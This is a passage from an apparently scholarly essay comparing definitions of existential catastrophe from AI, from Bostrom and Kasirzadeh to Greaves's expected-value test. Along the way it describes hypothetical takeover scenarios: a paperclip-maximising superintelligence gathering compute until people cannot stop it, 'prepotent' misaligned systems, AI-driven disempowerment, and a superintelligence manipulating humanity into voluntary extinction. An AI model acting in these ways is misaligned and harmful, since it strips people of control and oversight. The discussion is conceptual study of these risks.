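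Even the superintelligence entries depend more on an overwhelming advantage than on speed. A sudden leap matters because it gives everyone else no time to catch up. The same takeover would be possible if one group spent fifty years building a superintelligence that nobody else could match. By contrast, Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in an ordinary war.

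He also saw superintelligence as a possible remedy, a view close to Good's opening claim. He thought it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the invention of destructive nanotechnology and the building of defences. He therefore thought it would be good to develop superintelligence early, even though he listed it among the ways the world might end.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

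In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the usual scenarios show only one route to catastrophe. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Both routes lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, so her account differs from the usual one in how the loss happens, not in what is lost.

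She bases her causal account on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. Her example of the decisive route is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and each gain leaves people less able to stop it. On the accumulative route, many AI systems that are not superintelligent cause disturbances in many places. Each disturbance reaches only the parts of society connected to it, but the disturbances make one another worse, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

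Her example is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, and household devices have given criminals a way into power grids. Surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, and people who no longer trust their governments begin to riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

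No single system in this story is powerful enough to end civilisation. The story still depends on a crisis at the end, so the loss could be quick even though the build-up is slow. A quick loss helps the story fit existing definitions. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, writes that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Read strictly, this excludes gradual losses. But he also describes that moment as the point where we failed, and a slow decline can have such a point too, when recovery becomes impossible, even if nobody notices it at the time.

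Kasirzadeh considers the objection that when civilisations collapsed in the past, humanity survived and could recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That disruption is good evidence that a collapse could spread around the world, but much weaker evidence that the survivors could never rebuild, since the pandemic did not make recovery impossible.

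In 2002, Bostrom suggested one reason why the survivors of a collapse might never recover. Industrial civilisation may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach, and a primitive society might need them to climb back to our level. He added that rebuilding would be easier if plenty of information about our technology survived. An accumulative scenario needs an argument of this kind to get from worldwide collapse to permanent loss, but Kasirzadeh says little about what would keep the survivors in the example from recovering.

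*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues more modestly that AI could be an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes us less able to respond to one, without having to be a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to build or use worse weapons. Similarly, an AI arms race could discourage states from cooperating and encourage them to neglect safety. This argument doesn't require a new account of how civilisation would end, since the catastrophe could still come from a nuclear war or a pandemic. It also gives no reason to call the arms race itself an existential catastrophe.

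### Gradual disempowerment

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, groups accumulative risk with gradual disempowerment under "gradual loss of control". The distinction between them matters, however, because gradual disempowerment needs no triggering crisis and the economy could boom throughout.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want. People secure this partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because many other people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because the customer has earned money through useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes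 up about 70 per cent of GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour.

If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, this second kind of influence disappears. People no longer get most of their money from wages, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. A state that raises most of its taxes from AI companies has little incentive to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that do without it. All of this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Vinge had relied on the same competitive pressure to argue that no ban could stop a sudden leap, but this loss of influence requires only steady improvement in AI.

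Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be hard to reverse because each system affects the others. Voters might try to protect human jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion. Past regimes could treat people terribly, but they depended on their people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy or a state that no longer depended on people would not have this limit.

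In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. The hobbyists in Bostrom's 2002 appendix faced much the same prospects, either a shrinking share of the total or dying out. He said that whether a shrinking share qualified as a whimper depended on how much potential was lost.

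Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. They hold this even if nobody lives worse than people do now, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. People in the previous section's fair society, which stays at today's technology for a billion years, keep that ability but lack the technological power on which Bostrom's 2013 benchmark depends. A comfortable population in an AI-run economy might be surrounded by that power but have no say in its use. The "potential" lost is future capability in the fair society and control in the AI-run economy.

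### Survival, capacity and agency

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that people often confuse when they talk about AI eliminating humanity. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacities they need for a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, along with any realistic way of regaining it. Each outcome needs its own evidence. A process that destroyed global institutions would still have to reach people scattered across very different places to cause extinction. A population could also thrive while permanently disempowered.

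To have meaningful influence, people need working institutions through which they can challenge important decisions and change the rules. They don't have to supervise every machine. A city that lets an AI system run its electricity therefore keeps its influence if it can replace the system. Even almost complete dependence on AI doesn't amount to this endpoint if people could still realistically end that dependence.

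The classification changes which futures count as catastrophes. The table compares it with Bostrom's 2013 scheme for three futures, each assumed to be permanent.

| Future | Bostrom's 2013 scheme | Endpoint in Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|
| A fair, self-governing society stays at today's technology | Permanent stagnation | None while it lasts |
| AI systems master every technology, use it for worthless ends and keep people comfortable | Flawed realisation | Permanent disempowerment |
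| AI systems master every technology and use it very well, but people have no say | No catastrophe, if this realises enough of the achievable value | Permanent disempowerment |

The third future is the hardest to judge. Someone who thinks that running our own affairs is a large part of what makes a future good would call it a flawed realisation, and the two schemes would then agree. Someone who cares mainly about how well lives go might welcome it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests they serve, requires a value judgement. They also keep Bostrom's general wording about drastically curtailed potential. A reader who measures potential by technological maturity could use that wording, though not the three endpoints alone, to object to the fair society.

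They also note that the chance of avoiding every endpoint depends on how far the endpoints overlap. Suppose that some dangerous process leaves us a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three. If the endpoints are independent, we can multiply the three figures, which gives about a 73 per cent chance of avoiding them all. The chance is 90 per cent if the same futures would bring about all three, and 70 per cent if no future would bring about more than one.

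Estimates can also go wrong by leaving out slow routes. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and E the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C).

Suppose a catastrophe, C, has a probability of 10 per cent and would lead to an endpoint one time in five, which contributes 2 per cent to the total risk. If there is also a 3 per cent chance of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe, for instance through gradual disempowerment, the total is 5 per cent. Someone who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of the risk. These figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimate, but the chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe can be left out only if we have reason to think it is zero.

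### Could people reverse a slow loss?

A slow decline gives people time to notice and react. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they show societies sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can still decide whether to go through. Their decision depends on what they believe about the technology as well as on what it does. Just as a bank can fail because its customers think it is failing, alarm about AI could produce strikes, new laws or mass refusal long before the technology made them necessary.

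This is a fair challenge, although Jedlička overstates how little opposition the two accounts contain. In Kasirzadeh's, citizens resist surveillance and their governments respond with more of it, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "not necessarily", because the pressures on the economy, the state and culture spread from one to another. They also expect those who resist the pressure to automate to lose out eventually to those who don't. Both accounts therefore need to explain why resistance would keep failing. Kulveit and colleagues explain this better, since in their account people are losing the votes, wages and bargaining power they would use to resist. But this explanation applies only once the loss is well advanced. Early on, people still have most of their influence, and a society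 that acted then might keep it.

A slow loss that people could reverse would not be an existential catastrophe on any of the standard definitions, however much harm it did. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. So the objection bears on how probable these scenarios are, but one of them could still be permanent. People living through the decline might see their influence shrink every year without knowing whether they had already lost the chance to win it back.

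Opposition to a technological singularity could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that comes from expecting a technological singularity, whether or not one ever arrives. People who feared being displaced might force a change of course, or they might start a conflict as destructive as the technology they feared. Bostrom also treats some outcomes in which opponents succeed as existential risks. His 2002 list of crunches includes a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance to stop technological progress for good.

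## Who or what has to survive

Suppose conscious machines replaced every human being and then ran a thoughtful, happy civilisation for billions of years. Humanity would be extinct if the word means the species *Homo sapiens*, but thriving if it means all intelligent life that began on Earth, as it does for Bostrom. Two people could sign the same statement against human extinction without noticing that they disagreed about this future.

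### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

Greaves begins with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. She then revises it to capture what would be terrible from an impartial point of view, one with no special concern for humans. From that point of view, she thinks human extinction would probably be a far greater loss than the extinction of any other species now on Earth, for two reasons. Humans are highly sentient, which gives them a greater capacity for well-being than members of most other species. They are also intelligent enough to have developed technology that greatly increased their numbers and living standards, and no other species has a realistic prospect of settling space.

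Her first change is to add the word "premature", which Bostrom's 2013 definition also includes. The universe will eventually reach heat death, a state in which nothing can live, so an extinction that came as late as physics allowed would be irrelevant to any decision we could make.

Greaves also sees a problem with the word "human". She would not find it worrying in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species. It also need not be a catastrophe if something else replaced us as the dominant species, provided that it was also intelligent and sentient. The replacement might be enhanced posthumans or artificial intelligence, but she also allows for a competitor species that arose through mutation, independently of us. She therefore considers replacing "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

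The phrase "on Earth" is also wrong, because if Earth became uninhabitable after people had built equally good settlements on other planets, intelligent life could disappear from Earth without much loss of value. Deleting the phrase creates another problem: the death of all life from Earth would not count as a catastrophe if an unrelated alien civilisation survived in a distant galaxy. Greaves cares about how much value an event destroys, and aliens flourishing elsewhere don't reduce that loss. She settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

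Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" excludes aliens but includes beings with no connection to us. If humans died out next century and another intelligent species evolved here fifty million years later, that species would fit the phrase. Yet Bostrom says in *The Future of Humanity* that its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Ord avoids this difficulty by extending "humanity" only to new moral agents that *we* give rise to.

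Ord's requirement that successors be moral agents also differs from Greaves's test. A clever and contented creature with no grasp of right and wrong could pass Greaves's test but would fail Ord's. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Ord's warning that if we fail, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world.

### Deaths that do not count as extinction

These broader definitions all imply that every human being could die without an existential catastrophe, as long as suitable successors remained. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, by the philosopher Torres (2025), illustrates this with a definition by Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status. If a superintelligence killed more than eight billion people but counted as such a descendant, humanity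 would survive on this definition. Torres says we might still call the event a horrible catastrophe, but that it would be more like genocide than "omnicide", the murder of everyone.

This implication is less strange given that these definitions are meant to capture the loss of a long and valuable future. If our successors' future were as good as ours would have been, little of that value would be lost. Definitions built to measure losses on that scale are a poor guide to how bad a massacre is, since even eight billion deaths amount to less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's lowest estimate of what humanity could have.

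Bostrom's phrase "intelligent life" does not mention sentience, so unconscious machines might count as a continuation of humanity, if they count as life at all. He would still consider their takeover an existential catastrophe, but he would class it as a flawed realisation rather than extinction. Under Greaves's definition it would be extinction, because no sentient life from Earth would be left.

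Greaves adds in a footnote that even this need not be a catastrophe, because unconscious machines might create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. Her definition would still count this as extinction if those beings were as happy as possible but no more intelligent than sheep, because the machines would be intelligent and the other beings sentient, but nothing would be both. She ultimately wants large numbers of beings to have good lives throughout the long future, and intelligent, sentient life is only the most obvious way to achieve that.

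### Good extinction and bad extinction

Torres had already criticised Bostrom's wording in a 2015 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objecting, among other things, that "intelligent life" is vague. If a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees, it would be unclear whether intelligent life had survived. Chimpanzees do worse than people on IQ tests, but it would be wrong to say that they aren't intelligent. Greaves's account suggests that intelligent life would not have survived, because she has in mind the kind of intelligence that produces advanced technology, and chimpanzees lack it. But that answer depends on a view about what intelligence is for.

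The IEET essay also gives a counterexample to each of two definitions. The first definition equates existential risk with the extinction of our species. In the counterexample, *Homo sapiens* evolves over millions of years into *Gedanken experimentus*, a species wiser, healthier and more altruistic than we are. Our species has gone extinct, yet the result looks desirable. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

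The Problem of Bad Extinction is a counterexample to Bostrom's definition. In it, the first human mind uploaded to a computer is a religious extremist's. The upload copies itself many times, and the copies make themselves superintelligent and destroy humanity for religious reasons. They then master every technology, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and arguably fulfilled its potential, so by that definition no existential catastrophe has occurred, even though our whole lineage has died violently.

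Torres admits that the extremists fulfil life's potential only if we measure it roughly as transhumanists do. Bostrom could reply that his 2013 definition concerns *desirable* development, and that a universe full of murderous zealots isn't desirable. But if the killers' descendants became tolerant and kind within a thousand years, nearly all of the long future could still go as well as anyone hoped. The definition would then give no reason to call the killing an existential catastrophe, and many people would think that it should.

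As a tentative remedy, Torres suggests that an existential risk should threaten "our current population or any future population that we care about". The harm must also be worldwide, terminal and spread across generations. Ageing is worldwide and terminal, but it doesn't qualify because the population survives even though every individual dies. Becoming *Gedanken experimentus* is not a catastrophe because we would welcome it, but destruction by the extremists is. The definition gives the right answer in both cases, but its answers depend on who "we" are. Someone who would welcome machine successors and someone who would loathe them could apply it to the same event and reach opposite conclusions.

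In a later article for Salon (2023), Torres uses "terminal extinction" for the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* and "final extinction" for its disappearance without any successors. The evolution of *Gedanken experimentus* and the massacre by the uploads are both terminal extinctions but not final ones. Neither term implies a value judgment, so two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was bad.

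*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains what it refers to. Torres adds that if "humanity" means our species, we should classify the views of leading transhumanists and longtermists as "pro-extinctionist". The label fits the philosopher Derek Shiller, who, as Finneron-Burns reports, assumes that artificial beings would have much better lives than ours and concludes that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. It fits less well for someone who merely thinks that the end of our species need not be a disaster. Torres includes such people on the grounds that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world ruled by posthumans. A transhumanist could reject this prediction about how posthumans would treat us.

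### The case for *Homo sapiens*

Cremer and Kemp argue for studying the existing species, *Homo sapiens*, mainly because researchers can study it empirically and can ask its members, unlike posthumans, what kind of future they want. They object that the usual approach values existing people mainly as a means of creating beings whose lives would contain more value. They regard the fate of those beings as a separate inquiry, which need not be called existential risk.

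This is a good reason for a science of extinction to begin with our own species, but it doesn't show that losing the species would be worse than losing intelligent life, or even that it would be bad if something better followed. If researchers did ask people about their hopes for the future, some would presumably mention successors.

Finneron-Burns argues on philosophical grounds for keeping human beings in the definition, but she does not think their mere survival is enough. In one of her cases, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human being lives a wretched life. *Homo sapiens* still exists in all three, but she suspects most of us would say humanity was over.

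Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and holds that intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction. She argues against the view that humanity consists of certain abilities and achievements, whoever has them, which would allow uploaded minds to carry humanity on after the last human had died. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what is valuable from the point of view of the cosmos and what is valuable to us. There may be no less value of the first kind if machines write the music and make the discoveries, but it may matter to us that humans do these things, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

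The table applies three definitions to five outcomes, each assumed to be permanent.

| Has humanity gone extinct? | If it means *Homo sapiens* | If it means Greaves's intelligent, sentient life | On Finneron-Burns's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our descendants evolve into a wiser species | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Conscious machines replace everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unconscious machines replace everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
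| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | No | Yes, if nobody left counts as intelligent | Yes |
| Everyone lives a wretched life | No | No | Yes |

The appeal to kinship explains why people might care about their own species without assuming that human bodies have special worth in the universe. But it is unclear how far kinship extends. As a species evolves, each generation is born to the one before, so there may be no point at which parents stop recognising their own kind. An upload that remembered growing up with you might also seem closer to you than most living people do. Kinship therefore gives a stronger reason to exclude machines that have nothing in common with us than to exclude our remote descendants.

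Her answer in the last row also has a drawback, because it commits her to saying that humanity has gone extinct while billions of people are alive and suffering. It seems clearer to say that humanity has survived but lost most of what made survival worth having. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions include this kind of outcome because they cover lost potential as well as extinction.

### Human survival as the aim of AI research

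Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, take the survival of the human species as their goal because it is relatively concrete and most people can agree that it is important. They leave out Bostrom's permanent stagnation and flawed realisation, partly to avoid arguing about what makes a future worse than it should be. They also think most readers would not expect the word "existential" to cover such outcomes.

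In "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change. A prepotent system is "misaligned" if it would create conditions in which the human species could not survive. They think a prepotent system would probably be misaligned unless its makers took great care, because human bodies need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures. Machines already work under the ocean and on Mars, so conditions that suit machines could easily kill people.

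Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained. They suspect the answer makes little difference to most current research on keeping humanity safe. But it matters to their argument about the fragility of human bodies, because a digital mind doesn't need oxygen or food and could survive many changes that would kill a biological human.

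Survival is also a low threshold. A system that took over the Earth and kept a few thousand people in a reserve forever would not count as misaligned under this definition, provided that the species could survive there. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that a different threshold might make sense in work less focused on survival.

### Willing and unwilling replacement

Suppose conscious machines with lives at least as good as ours replace us. They might kill everyone, or people might freely decide to have no more children and leave the world to the machines, so that our species dies out over about 120 years.

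Bostrom, Greaves and Ord don't have to count either replacement as an existential catastrophe if the machines meet their respective tests. They can still judge the two differently and condemn the killing as the murder of eight billion people. When Bostrom writes that leaving our species behind "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", he is discussing evolution and self-modification, not killing.

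If humanity means *Homo sapiens*, both replacements are extinctions, but whether both are bad is a separate question. With some qualifications, Torres holds an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out is bad. On that view, the killing would be unimaginably terrible, but nothing would be bad about the voluntary end. Finneron-Burns would call both extinction, but in an earlier paper that Torres quotes, she argued that letting humanity die out would not be wrong if it did not harm the interests of people alive at the time against their will. Someone moved by kinship could still regret a voluntary replacement, much as one might regret the end of a language whose speakers had all chosen to switch to another.

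A total utilitarian would care a great deal whether anyone came after us. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres also quotes, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But if equally happy machines replaced us in equal or greater numbers, a total utilitarian would not have this objection to human extinction.

Critch and Krueger set voluntary extinction aside. They note that humanity could in principle have the ability to prevent its extinction at every stage and still not do so. They advise readers who care about the distinction between voluntary and involuntary extinction to read "human extinction" as "involuntary human extinction" in some places.

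It may be hard to tell whether a replacement is voluntary. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, and supposes that holders of the equivalence view would not object if it used good arguments. But the superintelligence is also extraordinarily good at social manipulation, and the people it persuaded might be unable to tell good arguments from manipulation. A species can also die out without everyone's agreement. Torres cites estimates that the minimum viable human population is between 150 and 40,000 people. If all but a hundred people chose to have no children, the remaining hundred would probably be too few to keep the species going, even if they wanted to.

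## Measuring the loss: potential and expected value

Definitions of existential risk that cover only extinction leave out a permanent world dictatorship. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use two imaginary dictatorships to work out what a better definition should measure.

### Two dictatorships

In one of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and everyone dies. If an existential catastrophe is the event that ends the existence of our descendants, then the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that the takeover did most of the damage, because after it something was bound to end humanity eventually. Bostrom's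 2013 definition fits their view, since the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

The other example is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe, and both answers are awkward. If it isn't one, the term leaves out an event we have the same reasons to prevent as the others. If it is one and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. They say the trouble is that "potential isn't binary". The takeover greatly reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it.

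For them, an event is therefore an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so the more likely escape from the regime is, the smaller the loss. This makes it possible to judge how bad the takeover was without first deciding whether the regime is permanent. For everyday use, they still recommend the term "extinction risk" when that is what people mean, because more people understand it.

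### From 100 to 1 to 0

To illustrate the definition, suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover. A future spent entirely under the regime is worth 0, no better than extinction, while an escape would restore a future worth 100. If the chance of escape is 1 per cent, the takeover reduces expected value to 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the regime perfects its surveillance years later and the last chance of escape disappears, expected value falls to 0.

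The takeover destroys 99 of the 100 units of expected value, and the loss of the last chance destroys the remaining one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that a story like this contains two existential catastrophes, even though the first loss is 99 times as large as the second.

Zach Stein-Perlman objects to this feature of fraction-based definitions in a reply to Linch (2021), in *How would you define "existential risk?"*. Once a catastrophe has left the future with almost no expected value, he argues, losing the remainder shouldn't count as another. He suggests that a precise definition might require expectations to fall by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible values spread around their average. (He doubts that a precise definition is useful at all, and would rather talk about expected value directly.)

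He doesn't say which spread he means. If it is the spread just before the event, his test excludes the loss of the last chance, because a 1 per cent chance of 100 has an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10. But it also excludes some extinctions, which is a worse result than the one he wanted to avoid. If a world has a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth nothing, the expected value is 40 and the standard deviation is about 49, so even the immediate death of everyone would fall short of the threshold.

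Counting both falls also makes sense for people living under the regime, since the 1 per cent chance is all they have left to protect. For people deciding beforehand what to work on, preventing the takeover is worth 99 times as much as preventing the later loss. They need to know how large each loss would be, as well as whether it qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

### Value lost in fact

A definition could instead be based on the value actually lost. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, with no mention of expectations. She measures the value of that future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This measure includes our effects on animals but excludes any pleasures enjoyed by aliens we never meet.

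On this definition, people could live through an existential catastrophe without being able to tell. In Greaves's version of the second dictatorship, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", the regime has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, so the takeover has about a 99 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe. If the regime fell early, the takeover would turn out not to have been one. People could still work to reduce existential risk beforehand, because risk is a matter of probability however one defines the catastrophe.

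The definition also counts some innocent events as catastrophes. Suppose you help someone across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later one of those people sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Your help has caused the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves finds it "arguably a little strange" to call this a catastrophe, but she sees no practical harm in doing so. Refusing to help might just as easily have led to a dictatorship, so nobody has a reason to put resources into preventing such help.

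One way to exclude the road crossing is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. The deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami are part of what we mean by the tsunami, which is partly why we call it a catastrophe. But most of the loss from an early extinction lies in the centuries that would have followed, so this rule would also exclude the clearest existential catastrophes. Another way is to require that the loss be reasonably predictable. Greaves thinks that anyone who adds this requirement might as well use expected value explicitly.

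### The formula and its zero point

Expected value depends on whose probabilities we use. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, meaning how likely each outcome is given the evidence a person has at a given time, whether or not that person has worked it out. These probabilities vary with the evidence, so she accepts that whether an event is an existential catastrophe is relative to an evaluator and a time.

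It might seem enough to say that a catastrophe is an event that makes these probabilities worse as time passes. But nobody is left to have any evidence after an extinction, and a dictatorship that kept its permanence secret might never change what its subjects had reason to believe. Greaves instead takes the probabilities at one time and asks how expected value would differ if we supposed that the event happens. Her initial version of the test is

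E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|X)]).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The value of the way the world turns out |
| p | The evaluator's evidential probabilities at the chosen time |
| E[V, p] | The expected value of the world on those probabilities |
| C | The event that may be an existential catastrophe |
| p(·\|C) | The probabilities after conditioning on C, which means treating C as something the evaluator has learned |
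| X | Humanity's immediate but painless extinction |
| α | The fraction, less than one, that counts as "large" |

The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the bracket on the right is the whole expected value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague. In the dictatorship example, expected value is 100 before the takeover, 1 after it, and 0 after extinction. The takeover reduces expected value by 99, more than 90 per cent of 100, so it qualifies.

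The extinction term supplies a zero point, which the phrase "a large fraction of expected value" lacks. If a distant alien civilisation contributed 10,000 units of value whatever happened on Earth, the takeover would reduce the expected value of the whole universe from 10,100 to 10,001, a loss of about 1 per cent. Subtracting the 10,000 units that would remain after our extinction makes the loss 99 out of 100 again.

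This works only if extinction would be very bad, which Greaves assumes but does not claim to have shown. Some people give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, and others think humanity's harm to other species outweighs the good it does. If someone expects the future to be worse than extinction, the bracket on the right is negative. Even an event that changes nothing then counts as an existential catastrophe, because zero is greater than any negative number. Greaves says that people with such views could still use the concept, and would probably apply it to a permanent totalitarian takeover, but they would need a different benchmark. Someone worried about our effect on animals, for instance, might measure losses against the value of human lives alone.

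### Bad news and bad events

Greaves illustrates a flaw in conditioning with a case called "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Let D be the event that everyone else finds out.

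Suppose that, before the discovery, people's evidence gives a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent, with a future worth 0, and a 90 per cent chance that it will fall, with a future worth 100. The expected value is then 90. Conditioning on the discovery makes permanence almost certain and reduces expected value to nearly 0, so the discovery meets the test for an existential catastrophe. Yet people seem only to have learned of a catastrophe that had already happened.

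This may do no harm. Greaves suggests that people could not make the bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely. But a commenter on the online announcement of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* objected that this reasoning seems to imply we should never investigate existential risks, in case we learn something bad. Greaves would also prefer a definition that counts the discovery as evidence of a catastrophe rather than as a catastrophe itself.

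She finds the remedy in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that contains a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Doing so is therefore excellent evidence that you will be rich, but it can't affect what is already inside. Conditioning on your choice makes it look as if the choice affects the contents. An alternative, called counterfactual imaging, is to consider what would happen if you made the choice, holding the past fixed.

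Imaging moves the probability of every possible world where the event doesn't happen to worlds where it does, divided according to how likely each of those would be to come about if the event happened. In "Secret lock-in", worlds where the regime is permanent become worlds where it is permanent and people find out. Worlds where it is not permanent become worlds where people get convincing but misleading evidence that it is. The chances remain 10 and 90 per cent, so expected value stays at 90 and the discovery is not a catastrophe. If the news led the resistance to give up, imaging would rightly count the resulting loss, because the news would have caused it.

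Greaves therefore replaces conditioning with imaging on both sides of the inequality. This leaves what she calls the "problem of old catastrophes". Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it ever since. On the evidence available in 2023, supposing that it began in 2010 changes nothing, so relative to 2023 it isn't an existential catastrophe. She replies that the relevant question is whether it *was* one, and that we should answer it with the probabilities people had beforehand. She adds that a similar problem arises in theories of scientific evidence, where a fact everybody already knows seems unable to support a new theory. Any solution to that problem should also work for old catastrophes.

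Objective probabilities would avoid both difficulties. Cotton-Barratt and Ord already had such probabilities in mind in 2015. In the discussion under the announcement, one of them explained that they were meant to stop discoveries from counting as catastrophes. When pressed on what an objective probability is, he suggested that it is roughly an average of what many hypothetical observers would believe. He said that to define existential risk, we could imagine an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

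Greaves instead suggests using the chances that appear in ordinary, large-scale descriptions of the world, and comparing expected value before and after the event. These can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if its laws are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of one and no event could change that probability. Even then, a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads in the everyday sense. In the same sense, John F. Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In "Secret lock-in", the chance of recovery falls when the regime takes over, and the discovery doesn't lower it further.

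The weakness of this approach is that the same outcome may have different chances at the many levels of description between physics and politics. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging because she finds this complication unhelpful, but she grants that someone more troubled by old catastrophes might choose differently. The two approaches agree about the main cases, since both count the takeover, but not its discovery, as an existential catastrophe.

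### Three readings of "potential"

In his 2020 definition, Ord went back to the word "potential", which he chose not to define precisely. Greaves considers three ways to make it precise.

Potential could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. If you skip a party where you would have met the love of your life, that future may be closed to you for good, so potential in this sense can shrink but never grow. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. You might meet the same person somewhere else. Even after human extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore everyone atom by atom. A more practical objection is that potential hardly falls under the dictatorship with the narrow escape hatch, because the best possible future is still available, even though people have a 99 per cent chance of never getting out.

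Ignoring futures that are too unlikely already requires probabilities, and it is more natural to weight the value of every future by its probability. Potential then becomes expected value, the reading Greaves recommends.

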